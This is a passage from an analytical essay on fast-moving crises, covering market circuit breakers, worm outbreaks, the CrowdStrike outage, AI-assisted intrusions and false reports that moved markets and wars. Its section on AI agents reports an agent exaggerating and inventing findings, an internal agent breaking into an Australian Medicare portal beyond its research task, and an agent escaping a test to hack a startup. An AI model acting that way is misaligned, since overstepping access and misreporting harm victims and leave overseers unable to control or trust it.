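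Suppose the optimist owns 90 per cent of the wealth and values the share at $100, while the pessimist values it at $90. Without a circuit breaker, the price is close to the wealth-weighted average, about $99. With one, the price at the moment of closure is $90, about $9 lower. If each owned half the wealth, the difference would be only about $5, from $95 to $90. This explains why, in the model, a circuit breaker can amplify volatility more when pessimists hold little of the wealth.

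The optimist expects the closure and starts selling early, which moves the price towards the threshold. Regulators who choose a threshold using data from before the rule existed will therefore underestimate how often the market will reach it. But the model leaves out panic and bad information, the problems that halts are supposed to solve, so it shows the harms of a halt much better than its benefits.

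### Evidence for and against the magnet effect

In the published version of that paper, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) added a test on real data. They measured how far the US market was from its next threshold at each moment between 2013 and 2020, using trades in S&P 500 futures. As the distance shrank, volatility and trading rose and sharp falls became more likely, as the model predicts. But bad news can lower prices and raise volatility at the same time, with or without a circuit breaker.

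*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found stronger signs of a magnet effect in China. Individual shares there also have daily price limits, and the pull of those limits increased as much as six-fold as the index came within 3 per cent of the market-wide threshold. This result is based on a small group of shares that hit their upper limit while most of the market was collapsing, so it may not apply to more typical shares.

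Evidence from March 2020 points the other way. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The Working Group argued that 7 per cent can't have been a special level because the index kept falling after each pause. This argument is weak because the 7 per cent pause can happen only once a day, so the level could not attract anybody after that. Stronger evidence is that the index fell 6.07 per cent on 11 March and then turned back, and that on 16 March it came within one percentage point of the second threshold without reaching it.

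These findings may be compatible. In the United States, a trader who missed the chance to sell in March 2020 had to wait 15 minutes. In China, a trader who failed to sell after the first pause risked being locked in until the next day, because the final threshold was only two percentage points away. The American halt of 1997 also led to a closure for the day, and its two thresholds were less than three percentage points apart. These cases suggest that a short pause is fairly harmless on its own but becomes dangerous when a small further fall would trigger a long closure.

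In the *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* model, a halt triggered by volatility instead of price reduces the magnet effect. Chen recommends wider thresholds for markets that are normally more volatile, and wants regulators to look for direct evidence of disorderly trading.

The effect of a halt also depends on why people are selling. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, model traders who sell only because they fear that buyers will soon be scarce, and find that a well-calibrated halt can prevent such a run. Magnani and Munro (2020), in *Dynamic runs and circuit breakers*, compared trading with and without a halt in a laboratory market under similar conditions. A halt could help participants who received good information by giving them time to learn the true state of the market, but it could make their trading worse if the information was poor.

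### Nearly 1,300 halts in one morning

On 24 August 2015, out-of-date prices in the S&P 500 index prevented a market-wide trading halt. US share prices fell sharply at the opening, and a fund that tracks the index was soon 7.8 per cent below its previous close. But the index itself, which the circuit breaker depended on, fell by no more than 5.2 per cent, according to an SEC staff note reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The New York Stock Exchange had been slow to open many of its shares, and the index was still using Friday's prices for them.

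InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that price bands triggered 1,278 halts in individual securities, 1,058 of them in exchange-traded products. Most of these products are funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Traders normally keep a fund's price in line with the value of its holdings, just as they align prices between exchanges. That morning they often couldn't tell what the holdings were worth, because many of the shares had not started trading or were paused.

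The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) compares three funds that track the S&P 500. Two had no halts, and the gap between their buying and selling prices was about six times its usual size. The third halted twice, and between the halts its gap widened to more than 250 times the average. The funds hold the same shares, so the value of their holdings can't explain the difference.

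This comparison is about as close as real markets come to showing the same morning with and without a halt. But the third fund must already have had a problem before its first halt, so the halts may have been partly a symptom of it. The analysis was also exploratory. It covers 462 funds, 90 of which had at least one halt (the SEC's cover memo mistakenly says 90 had none). Halts were much rarer among the most heavily traded funds.

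Halting one security can also protect others. Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, concluded that suspensions may not improve trading in the suspended share but do limit the spread of trouble to other shares when the market is falling. The rest of the London market could keep trading during a suspension, whereas the American funds could not be priced properly without prices for the shares they held.

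The way trading restarts also seems to matter. In March 2020, some US exchanges extended a fund's reopening auction if the price was heading outside a set range, which gave more buyers time to arrive. The Working Group found that funds with this safeguard were less likely to pause again within 30 minutes than funds without it, though the two sets of funds traded on different exchanges and may have differed in other ways.

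### Markets without a common halt

Cryptocurrency platforms operate day and night, and most have no shared rule for halting trading. On 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened China with new tariffs of 100 per cent, Bitcoin fell by more than a tenth and many smaller coins fell much further. The data company CoinGlass counted about $19 billion of liquidations within a day, measured by the value of the positions closed rather than the amount people lost. CoinGlass thought the true total was higher because one large platform reported only some of its liquidations.

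A liquidation is an automatic sale. Someone who puts up $1,000 and borrows $9,000 to buy $10,000 of Bitcoin has nothing left after a 10 per cent fall, so the platform sells the Bitcoin shortly before that point. The sale lowers the price, which can trigger the next borrower's liquidation. A simultaneous halt on all platforms could have interrupted these sales and given borrowers time to add money. If only one platform had halted, traders would have kept selling on the others.

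The comparison does not show that halts would have saved $19 billion. Crypto traders can borrow far more against their money than ordinary buyers of US shares, which would make a crash worse under any rules. A halt also leaves lenders exposed, because the price may be much lower when trading resumes. The S&P 500 fell less than 3 per cent that day, well short of its own threshold for a halt.

Conventional markets are moving towards longer hours. In November 2024 the SEC approved a stock exchange, 24X, that planned to open for 23 hours each weekday. The trading firm Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers* points out that coordinated halts in the United States do not apply outside regular hours. But since October 2020 CME has limited overnight moves in S&P 500 futures to 7 per cent, with a second, moving limit of 3.5 per cent. These limits apply only to CME's own contracts.

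### South Korea's repeated halts

Tariffs sent the S&P 500 down about 6 per cent on 4 April 2025 without triggering a halt. Halts have since faced a much harder test in South Korea. On 6 November 2026 its main index, the KOSPI, fell more than 8 per cent within three minutes of opening, and trading stopped for 20 minutes. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) counts this as the exchange's tenth circuit breaker of the year. By comparison, the US rule halted trading on only five days between 1988 and the end of March 2020.

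The halts did not stop investors from changing their minds about technology shares. The KOSPI stood at about 6,212 during a halt on 28 July, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). By 23 November it had fallen by about a third, to 4,211. By Chen's reasoning, an 8 per cent threshold may now be too tight for such a volatile market.

South Korea also has a halt that applies only to program trading, known as a sidecar. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) explains that if index futures stay down at least 5 per cent for a minute, program trading in KOSPI shares stops for five minutes, while people can keep trading. On 15 October the exchange used sidecars on both of its main markets, but both still fell 8 per cent and halted completely, as Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge 8 pct,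 triggering consecutive circuit breakers on KOSPI* (2026) reports. People were selling too, and foreign investors contributed heavily to the fall. A list of full halts is weak evidence of how often sidecars work, because it leaves out the days when a sidecar was enough.

### Whether hostile states could copy them

On 8 May 2025, while India and Pakistan were attacking each other with drones and missiles, Pakistan's stock exchange paused trading after a steep fall in prices. The fighting continued until the two governments agreed to a ceasefire two days later.

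Two rivals could probably agree on a threshold in advance if both could measure it. A line on a map would be easier to agree on than "hostile behaviour", which each side's software would judge differently. Even a single published number can be wrong when people most need it, as happened in August 2015 even though nobody was trying to falsify it.

A known threshold could also create a magnet effect. After the UN Security Council called for a ceasefire in Lebanon on 11 August 2006, Israel expanded its ground offensive, and more than 30 of its soldiers died before the fighting stopped on 14 August. Armies rush to improve their position before a lasting halt, much as Chinese investors had reason to sell before the market closed for the day. A 15-minute pause would give armies less reason to hurry, because they would lose little by waiting, but it would also give diplomats very little time.

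A pause that covers every party is harder to arrange between governments than between exchanges. US exchanges can halt trading in every listed share because they all follow the same rules, which the SEC can enforce. Two governments can bind only the forces they control, which leaves out allies, militias and hackers. Even a one-minute gap in coverage, like the one at CME, could give a missile enough time to hit a ship.

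During a trading halt, traders can read the news and see new orders arriving. Rival commanders would have satellites and perhaps a telephone line, but each would suspect the other of lying. If Magnani and Munro's result carries over to war, a pause with poor information could leave both sides more frightened than before. A pause would help most after an accident that one side can quickly explain and the other can check.

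After a trading halt, an exchange collects everyone's orders and reopens at a single price, so nobody gains by moving first. Military pauses have no obvious equivalent, and whichever side fires first when one ends may have a large advantage. Rivals could reduce that danger by agreeing to keep weapons switched off until both governments approve, but neither could easily verify that the other had complied.

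US exchanges also test their halt messages four times a year. Preparations for a 2019 test revealed that the main exchanges had different plans for reopening after a full-day closure. They fixed the problem in March 2020, the month trading stopped four times. The New York Stock Exchange has since proposed to join every industry-wide test and to help write a report after each market-wide halt, according to the SEC. Rival navies could rehearse a stop signal without revealing how their weapons choose targets, and would at least learn whether the message gets through.

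## Cyber incidents and the record of retaliation

Governments have usually taken months to respond to fast-spreading cyber attacks, and have often done nothing in public. Malicious code can reach most of its victims before anyone works out what it is, because nobody can halt the whole internet the way a stock exchange can halt trading. That speed makes a cyber attack seem an obvious way to start a flash war, but how fast an attack spreads and how fast a government retaliates need separate evidence.

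### How fast the damage spreads

On 25 January 2003, a malicious program called Slammer began spreading between computers that ran Microsoft's database software. It was a worm, meaning that it could spread without anyone opening a file. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that it infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in all. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same team, reports that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected machine becomes 75,000 in about 2 minutes and 20 seconds. Code Red, a 2001 worm that doubled every 37 minutes, would have needed about ten hours.

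Slammer's spread slowed after about three minutes because its copies were competing for the same connections. So even the internet has a kind of friction, but it was a poor safeguard because the congestion itself did the harm. Slammer's traffic knocked out cash machines, led airlines to cancel flights and disrupted an emergency call centre near Seattle, even though it carried no instructions to steal or delete anything.

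Network operators reacted quickly by human standards, and many were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour. This relieved the congestion, but Moore and colleagues found that it did nothing to limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every machine it could. Installing the fix that Microsoft had released about six months before the outbreak would have prevented infection.

NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine in June 2017, did much more lasting damage. Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) describes how Sandworm, a hacking group within Russian military intelligence, hid it in an update to popular Ukrainian accounting software. Five days later the hackers activated it, and it spread by itself through company networks and destroyed the data on each computer it infected. An expert who helped with the clean-up estimated that it disabled 500,000 computers in Ukraine.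 It also hit organisations in 65 countries, including Rosneft, Russia's own state oil company. Forensic evidence suggests that the hackers underestimated how far it would spread.

The most disruptive recent case was an accident. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed its customers' Windows computers. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected about 8.5 million machines, which works out to roughly 109,000 a minute. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Withdrawing the update protected computers that connected later, but did not fix those that had already crashed. Staff had to repair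 many of them by hand, one at a time, and some airlines took days to recover.

### AI agents as intruders

Unlike a worm, which repeats what its author wrote, an AI agent can choose its next step based on what it finds. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind the campaign. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

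Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, at times making several requests a second. People chose the targets and then stepped in at only a few points, to approve the move from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to get further in, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

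The attackers thus kept a human in the loop at fairly sensible points, but that person was there to make the operation succeed and had no reason to protect the victims. The attackers also had to check the AI's work carefully, because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported obtaining passwords that did not work and presented public information as a secret discovery.

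In mid-2026 an AI agent broke into an Australian government system without any hacker directing it. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament. On 19 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

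OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review that covered billions of agent runs. OpenAI took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email, three months after the breach.

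The government made the breach public later that month (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI apologised for the intrusion and its handling of it in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Australia set up a taskforce and ordered a review. This calm response was easy because Australia is an ally of the United States and the agent had done little damage.

A Chinese ministry that found the same agent in its network might well have blamed the American government. If the ministry had complained in July, OpenAI could not have explained what happened, because the company apparently didn't know.

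### Whether states hit back

Political scientists have tried to count how often cyber attacks escalate. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness collected publicly known cyber incidents between rival states from 2001 to 2011. They found 110, involving only 20 of the 126 pairs of active rivals. With Benjamin Jensen, they later extended the list to 272 operations through 2016. Escalation was rare. Many victims did not visibly respond, and those that did usually responded at a similar level of severity.

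The data cover only what became public, so they miss any retaliation that stayed secret. They also cover only operations that governments chose to launch, and governments probably avoided attacks that they expected to provoke a violent response. Most of the operations were spying or fairly mild disruption, so the record provides little evidence of how a state would respond to one that killed hundreds of people.

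Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider studied that problem with survey experiments. They described attacks on the United States to members of the American public, varying the means but not the damage. People were less willing to support military retaliation for a cyberattack than for an attack with conventional weapons. The method of attack therefore seems to matter in its own right, though a president facing real casualties might not react as survey respondents do.

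Erica and Shawn Lonergan attribute the restraint to the nature of cyber tools. Hackers need time to get into a particular system, so a government can't count on having a harsher cyber response ready during a crisis. The effects are uncertain and often temporary. Secrecy also reduces the pressure on leaders to respond, because they have not been publicly humiliated. A cyber attack can also replace a more violent response. After President Trump cancelled his strike on Iran in June 2019, US forces reportedly disabled Iranian computers that had helped to plan attacks on ships. Nobody died, and no immediate fighting followed.

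The response to NotPetya also fits the Lonergans' argument. The United States publicly blamed Russia in February 2018, almost eight months after the attack, and imposed sanctions the next month. It charged six Russian officers in October 2020. Maschmeyer counts these as serious consequences that the hackers had not foreseen, but they fell well short of war.

One exception came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers. The two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes, so the hacking did not start the fighting, but it gave Israel another target. Restraint may be weaker during a war, which is also when armed forces are most likely to automate.

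The historical record is also limited because people made all these decisions and had weeks or months to make them. They spent part of that time working out who was responsible. If AI speeds up that work, leaders may have to respond while the public is still angry.

AI could also raise the number of operations. The data include 272, or about 17 a year. If each carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a war, a figure chosen only for illustration, 17 a year would mean roughly one war every 60 years, and 1,000 a year would mean one war a year. This assumes the risk per operation stays the same. It might fall as governments got used to the operations, but nobody knows whether it would.

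### Why cyber attacks are often slow

Maschmeyer argues that hackers face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Speed is how soon an operation produces an effect after it starts. Intensity combines the severity of the damage with the number of targets. Control covers both the system under attack and the consequences. Improving any one tends to make the other two worse, and hackers can maximise two at most.

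Hackers work secretly inside systems that other people designed. When they hurry, they have less time to learn how a system works, so they make mistakes. Attacking more computers raises the risk that a victim will notice. Greater precision takes more study and testing and usually means fewer targets.

Maschmeyer tested the idea on five Russian operations against Ukraine. The table shows the four most relevant here. The figures for power lost in 2015 come from other published accounts.

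| Operation | Preparation | Effect | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut in western Ukraine, 2015 | 19 months | About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours | The hackers stayed in the system partly by luck |
| Power cut in Kyiv, 2016 | 31 months | Engineers restored power in 75 minutes | A basic error stopped the part that could have caused lasting damage |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | An estimated 500,000 computers disabled in Ukraine | It spread to 65 countries, including Russia |
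| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets | The hackers limited its spread, but 65 per cent of victims were in Russia |

By this measure NotPetya took six months, even though it could cross a company's network in minutes. Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases similarly took 18 months of preparation before a flight of a few minutes. Cyber attacks avoid most physical friction, but learning how someone else's system works takes a lot of effort, which delays them in much the same way.

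The table is modest evidence for a general rule, since one hacking group carried out all four attacks in one conflict. BadRabbit also fits the rule poorly. The hackers spent twice as long on it as on NotPetya, to control it better, but most of the victims were still Russian.

Healey (2022) objected that the theory ignores several important factors and so underrates what cyber operations can achieve. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that cyber operations can be useful in many settings but become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. If he is right, they are least useful in a fast-moving crisis, which would make a cyber flash war less likely.

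Governments can leave themselves much less to do in a crisis by breaking into networks years ahead. In 2024, American agencies reported that Chinese hackers had kept access to some US infrastructure networks for at least five years. But an attacker can lose such access overnight if the victim finds it or replaces the equipment.

### Which limits AI loosens

Timothy Neslony, an American officer with more than 20 years in cyber operations, thinks the trade-off is due more to staffing than to technology. In *Cyber Operations Aren’t Slow — Our Thinking Is* (2026), he writes that US Cyber Command's operational force has about 6,200 people, but only dozens can build and adapt tools during an operation. The rest depend on tools those few have made in advance. He wants AI agents to take over the slow tasks, such as exploring a network and choosing a tool, so that ordinary operators can deliver results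 within 30 minutes.

This is a practitioner's opinion, and he offers no measurements. The Anthropic case partly supports it. The AI found a weakness and prepared to use it within hours, and the hackers could work on many targets at once. AI therefore seems to shorten preparation and increase the number of possible targets.

The hackers in that campaign were stealing information, which is much easier than damaging a power station. Sabotage of that kind requires detailed knowledge of particular machines, and attackers often can't test their work without copies of the equipment. AI can help people understand such machines, but no public case from 2025 or 2026 shows an agent causing lasting physical damage.

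The evidence on control is less encouraging. In the espionage campaign, the AI misreported what it had found. The Medicare agent sought data it had no permission to see, though OpenAI wanted only research on spending. Speed also made the spying easier to spot, since Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. The models in that campaign are more than a year old and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes, but a competent agent can still do something its owner never asked for.

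If AI loosens the limits on the speed and scale of cyberattacks more than it improves attackers' control over them, attacks like NotPetya would become easier to produce. That would be worrying even if no government wanted a wider conflict, because an attack that spills into third countries gives more governments a reason to respond, and the attackers may not be able to stop it.

### An accidental kill switch

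In May 2017, a month before NotPetya, a worm called WannaCry encrypted files around the world and demanded payment to unlock them. It forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that the worm tried to contact a web address that nobody owned. He registered it for about $11, hoping to track the infections. Copies of WannaCry that could reach the address then shut down.

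WannaCry is probably the clearest case of a kill switch stopping a worldwide cyber attack, though this happened by accident, about seven hours after the outbreak began. By most estimates, the worm infected more than 200,000 computers. The switch could not recover files that were already encrypted, and it did not help machines on networks that blocked its address. Within days, other people released altered versions of the worm without the switch.

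The switch worked because it was in every copy and an outsider could trigger it. Attackers have reason not to give victims such a switch, but some build in limits of their own. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges around 2010, was set to stop spreading after a certain date. States that worry about losing control could set such limits more often, though an expiry date years away would not have contained NotPetya.

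### Slower updates

Releasing the faulty update in stages would have limited CrowdStrike's 2024 outage, and the company already did this with its main software. New versions went first to its own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The faulty file belonged to a separate category of rapid updates, which CrowdStrike used to respond to new threats and sent out without those stages. An automated check had passed the file because of a bug, and staff trusted the check partly because earlier updates of the same type had worked.

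CrowdStrike promised to stage the release of its rapid updates too, and CRN's *CrowdStrike* reports that the company later changed its system to do so. If the first stage had covered 1 per cent of the machines and lasted long enough for someone to notice the crashes, about 85,000 computers would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

Staged release delays protection. If each stage takes an hour, most customers wait at least an hour for a defence against a new attack, and Slammer needed only ten minutes to spread. Staged release therefore makes most sense for routine updates. The CrowdStrike outage involved a routine update, which was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, not to stop a live attack.

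Customers face a similar choice about when to install updates. A firm that waited a week would have avoided the poisoned accounting update, because NotPetya went off after five days, though the worm could still have reached it from another company's network. A week's delay would still have left the firm protected against Slammer and WannaCry, whose fixes had been available for about six months and two months, respectively. AI may shorten the time between a fix and an attack, because an agent can start looking for unpatched computers once the fix reveals where the weakness was.

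### Isolation and account suspension

Disconnecting a network can stop a worm, but usually only if it happens before the worm arrives. The NotPetya worm wiped almost every copy of the records that the Danish shipping company Maersk needed to rebuild its network. The journalist Andy Greenberg later reported that one copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken the local office offline. The office's connection was too slow to send the data, so staff flew a hard drive to Britain.

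Isolation often has gaps. Stuxnet got into a plant with no internet connection, probably on a memory stick. The Science Media Centre's *EXPERT REACTION* describes how an OpenAI agent got out of a test in 2026, reached the open web and hacked a startup. Disconnected machines also miss security fixes and are less useful. Another option is manual control, which Ukrainian engineers switched a substation to when they restored power to Kyiv in 2016. That works only where people still know how to run the equipment without software.

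Suspending an attacker's accounts takes fewer resources and does not harm the victim's network. Anthropic banned the spies' accounts as it found them, over ten days. The bans came too late for the victims of intrusions that had already succeeded, but they presumably disrupted the group's later work. Nobody outside the group knows whether it moved to another company's model. Attackers who run a freely available model on their own computers have no account to suspend.

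An automatic limit on suspicious activity would act sooner than an investigation, but it would also sometimes cut off honest security testers, whose work looks similar from the outside. The spies had pretended to be testers because of this similarity.

### Automated defence and counterattack

On 27 April 2026 the US Army invited 14 technology executives to the Pentagon to discuss a hypothetical crisis in the Indo-Pacific in 2027, in which an enemy used AI to launch waves of cyber attacks that adapted faster than human defenders could respond. According to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, concluded that telling people to "patch faster" was unrealistic. He wanted a "risk continuum" that would set how much freedom AI agents should have in different circumstances. Brandon Pugh,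 the Army's principal cyber adviser, suggested that more risk might be acceptable in war than in peacetime.

The half-day event was a seminar without a step-by-step simulation, and it gave no definitive answer. It could not show whether more autonomy would have worked, because the scenario assumed that people were too slow. Many of the executives came from companies that sell AI or security software, including OpenAI, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). The Army planned to start testing promising tools within 30 to 90 days, so it may have the tools before it has rules for using them.

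Pugh wants agents that can respond to an intrusion as well as detect it, and "respond" could cover very different actions. An agent might block a connection or disconnect an infected computer on the Army's own network. A mistake could cause serious disruption, as CrowdStrike's did, and an enemy might deliberately trigger the defences to make the Army shut down its own systems. But the damage stays within the Army's network, and people can usually reverse it.

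Hitting back at the attacker's computers is far more dangerous. Neither account of the exercise shows the Army planning to automate this, but in 2014 Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor, told Wired that the National Security Agency was working on a program called MonsterMind that could strike back automatically. He worried that it might hit an innocent country, because attackers route their traffic through other people's machines. If software identified the source correctly 99 per cent of the time and answered 1,000 attacks a day, it would still hit ten wrong targets daily.

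Attackers can also plant false clues. When hackers disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, their code contained clues pointing to North Korea. Investigators eventually traced the attack to the Russian unit that had released NotPetya. An automated system that acted on the first clues could have attacked North Korea within seconds, and a similar North Korean system could then have retaliated for a real attack.

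## False information and tests of slowing it

A trading program can act on a false report within a second. Changing what people believe usually takes longer, and changing a government's policy can take longer still. The number of people who see a claim is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The mistaken intelligence report about a Chinese ship circulated only within the US military, but aircraft took off because of it.

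### Three false reports that moved share prices

Share prices show how quickly people and programs act on false news. On 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report falsely that there had been explosions at the White House and that President Obama had been injured. The Dow fell from 14,697 to 14,554, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). The S&P 500 briefly lost $136.5 billion in value, according to Reuters data cited in Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*.

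On 22 May 2023, a picture of smoke beside an office building spread online with the false claim that it showed an explosion near the Pentagon. *Fake Image of Pentagon Explosion Briefly Sends Jitters Through Stock Market* (Marcelo, 2023) cites experts who said an AI program had probably made the picture. The Russian state outlet RT and an account posing as part of Bloomberg News repeated the claim.

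The largest swing came on 7 April 2025, after a headline claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day tariff pause for every country except China.

| False claim | Price movement | Time to correction | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House explosions, 2013 | Dow down about 1% in three minutes | 5 minutes | Within about five minutes |
| Pentagon explosion, 2023 | S&P 500 down 0.3% | About 20 minutes | After about ten minutes |
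| Tariff pause, 2025 | Shares swung by about 8% in half an hour | 22 minutes | About half an hour after the first post |

In 2013 the Associated Press issued its correction at 1:12 p.m., five minutes after the false tweet (Associated Press, 2013). The Dow recovered within five minutes of its plunge (The Christian Science Monitor, *Stocks surge after fake tweet scare*), so some of the recovery probably came before most traders saw the correction. Twitter suspended the account only after 15 minutes and about 4,000 retweets (ABC News, *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House*, 2013). The 2023 dip, which followed a fake image of a Pentagon explosion, lasted ten minutes (AFP, *Fake image of a Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral*, 2023), while local authorities took up to 20 minutes to debunk the image, according to Tom Kertscher of the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

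The tariff headline distorted a noncommittal answer that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, had given on television that morning. According to the timeline in *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause* (Czopek, 2025), prices were rising from 10:09 a.m., and the first post on X appeared at 10:11, from an account with about 700 followers. An account with 850,000 followers repeated the headline two minutes later. Its owner said the market's movement had helped make the headline seem credible. The business channel CNBC then mentioned the headline while trying to explain the rally, and Reuters ran a story crediting CNBC.

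The claim was pushing the price up, and the rising price had become evidence for the claim. In a flash war, return fire would seem to confirm a false alarm in much the same way.

CNBC reported the White House's denial at 10:33, and shares had lost more than $2.2 trillion of their gains by 10:40, according to The Journal, an Irish news site. The S&P 500 closed down only 0.2 per cent, according to Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025). The US market-wide circuit breaker could not have interrupted the rally, because it responds only to falls.

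Two days later, Trump did suspend many of the tariffs for 90 days. The shares examined in *Understanding Sectoral Responses to Tariff Uncertainty via a High-Dimensional Mediation Analysis* (2026) rose about 8.3 per cent on average that day. Traders had some reason to find the false headline plausible.

The quality of the fake seems to have mattered less than the economic importance of the claim. The image that was probably made with AI moved prices least, while the largest swing began with a garbled interview. All three cases are famous because prices moved, so we can't use them to estimate how often false reports affect markets.

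### False claims in two wars

Millions of people saw false claims during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. One claim on X, that India had destroyed Karachi's port, received 2 million views, according to *Missiles and misinformation* by ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate (2025) found coordinated campaigns of false information on both sides and said that major Indian television channels had amplified false claims. Indian channels also reported that Pakistan's prime minister had surrendered, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in Global Voices' *Fake visuals, defamed civilians, and fabricated wars* (2026). The magazine South Asian Voices described deepfake videos of each country's prime minister admitting defeat.

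On 9 May, Pakistan's foreign office accused India of encouraging disinformation to create a pretext for aggression (Arab News, *Indian state encouraging ‘disinformation’ to create pretext for aggression against Pakistan*, 2025). Pakistani officials could easily check whether Karachi's port was still standing, but they had to guess why Indian television was reporting its destruction. According to South Asian Voices, the Indian navy later said it had prepared to strike Karachi but never did. A Pakistani commander who took the broadcasts as a sign of a coming attack would therefore have been nearly right.

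No public evidence shows that either government ordered a strike because of a false report. Both had their own intelligence, and their armies had a telephone hotline. False reports of victory might have increased public pressure to keep fighting, or made it easier for leaders to declare success and stop.

India also tried to suppress false claims. Arab News' *No truce in India-Pakistan disinformation war* reports that India ordered X to block more than 8,000 accounts and banned over a dozen Pakistani YouTube channels, including news outlets. A government fact-checking unit refuted more than 60 claims, many of them about Pakistani victories. A government at war has much less reason to correct false reports of its own successes.

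In the 2026 Iran war, a fake video is known to have reached a head of government. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit the aircraft carrier USS *Abraham Lincoln*, and fabricated pictures showed it burning. US Central Command replied that the missiles had not come close (The Debrief, *Disinformation Surges Online as Iran War Fuels Viral False Claims*). In March Trump said he had seen a video of the burning ship and phoned his generals, who told him it was fake (Coast FM, *Trump fooled by fake AI video*, 2026).

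One phone call was enough because the US Navy knew the condition of its own ship, but claims about an enemy's forces are harder to check. Trump also made the opposite mistake when he said that Iran's explosive boats did not exist, although Reuters had verified images of them, according to StratNews Global's *Trump alleges Iran used AI as disinformation weapon*. A leader who has been fooled by false information may later doubt a real warning.

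On 30 August, Trump posted an AI-generated video of explosions and wrote that Kharg Island, Iran's main oil export hub, was "being blown to smithereens". US and Iranian forces had just exchanged fire for the first time since July. Several hours later, Stewart and Lawder found no evidence of an attack on the island (*Trump posts AI video of Iran's Kharg in 'smithereens'*, 2026). Walker reported that the Defense Department corrected the post (*Trump Shares AI Video*, 2026). An Iranian deputy oil minister called Trump's posts "laughable" (bne IntelliNews, *Iran says Kharg oil hub remains operational after Trump AI video*, 2026).

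Iran attacked bases in Jordan and the United Arab Emirates around that time, but it said it was responding to a real American strike on another island, Larak. Oil prices also rose, but real attacks were under way, so nobody can say how much the video contributed.

An earlier false post had a clearer effect on oil. On 10 March the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, wrote that the US Navy had escorted a tanker through the Strait of Hormuz, then deleted the post within minutes. That afternoon US crude was 14 per cent below the previous day's price, according to Argus Media's *Hormuz escort claim pushes oil futures lower* (2026). Bloomberg's *US Didn’t Escort Tanker Through Hormuz, Refuting Wright Post* (2026) says prices were already falling, so the post caused only part of that drop.

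Corrections do not remove a fake from circulation. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows American Carrier On Fire After Iranian Missile Attack* (2026) documents that a video of a burning American carrier, online since at least March, was spreading again in September as footage of a new attack.

### How far chatbots change opinions

A message can change someone's opinion only if it reaches them and they accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate steps. Chatbots are very good at getting people to accept an argument once a conversation has started.

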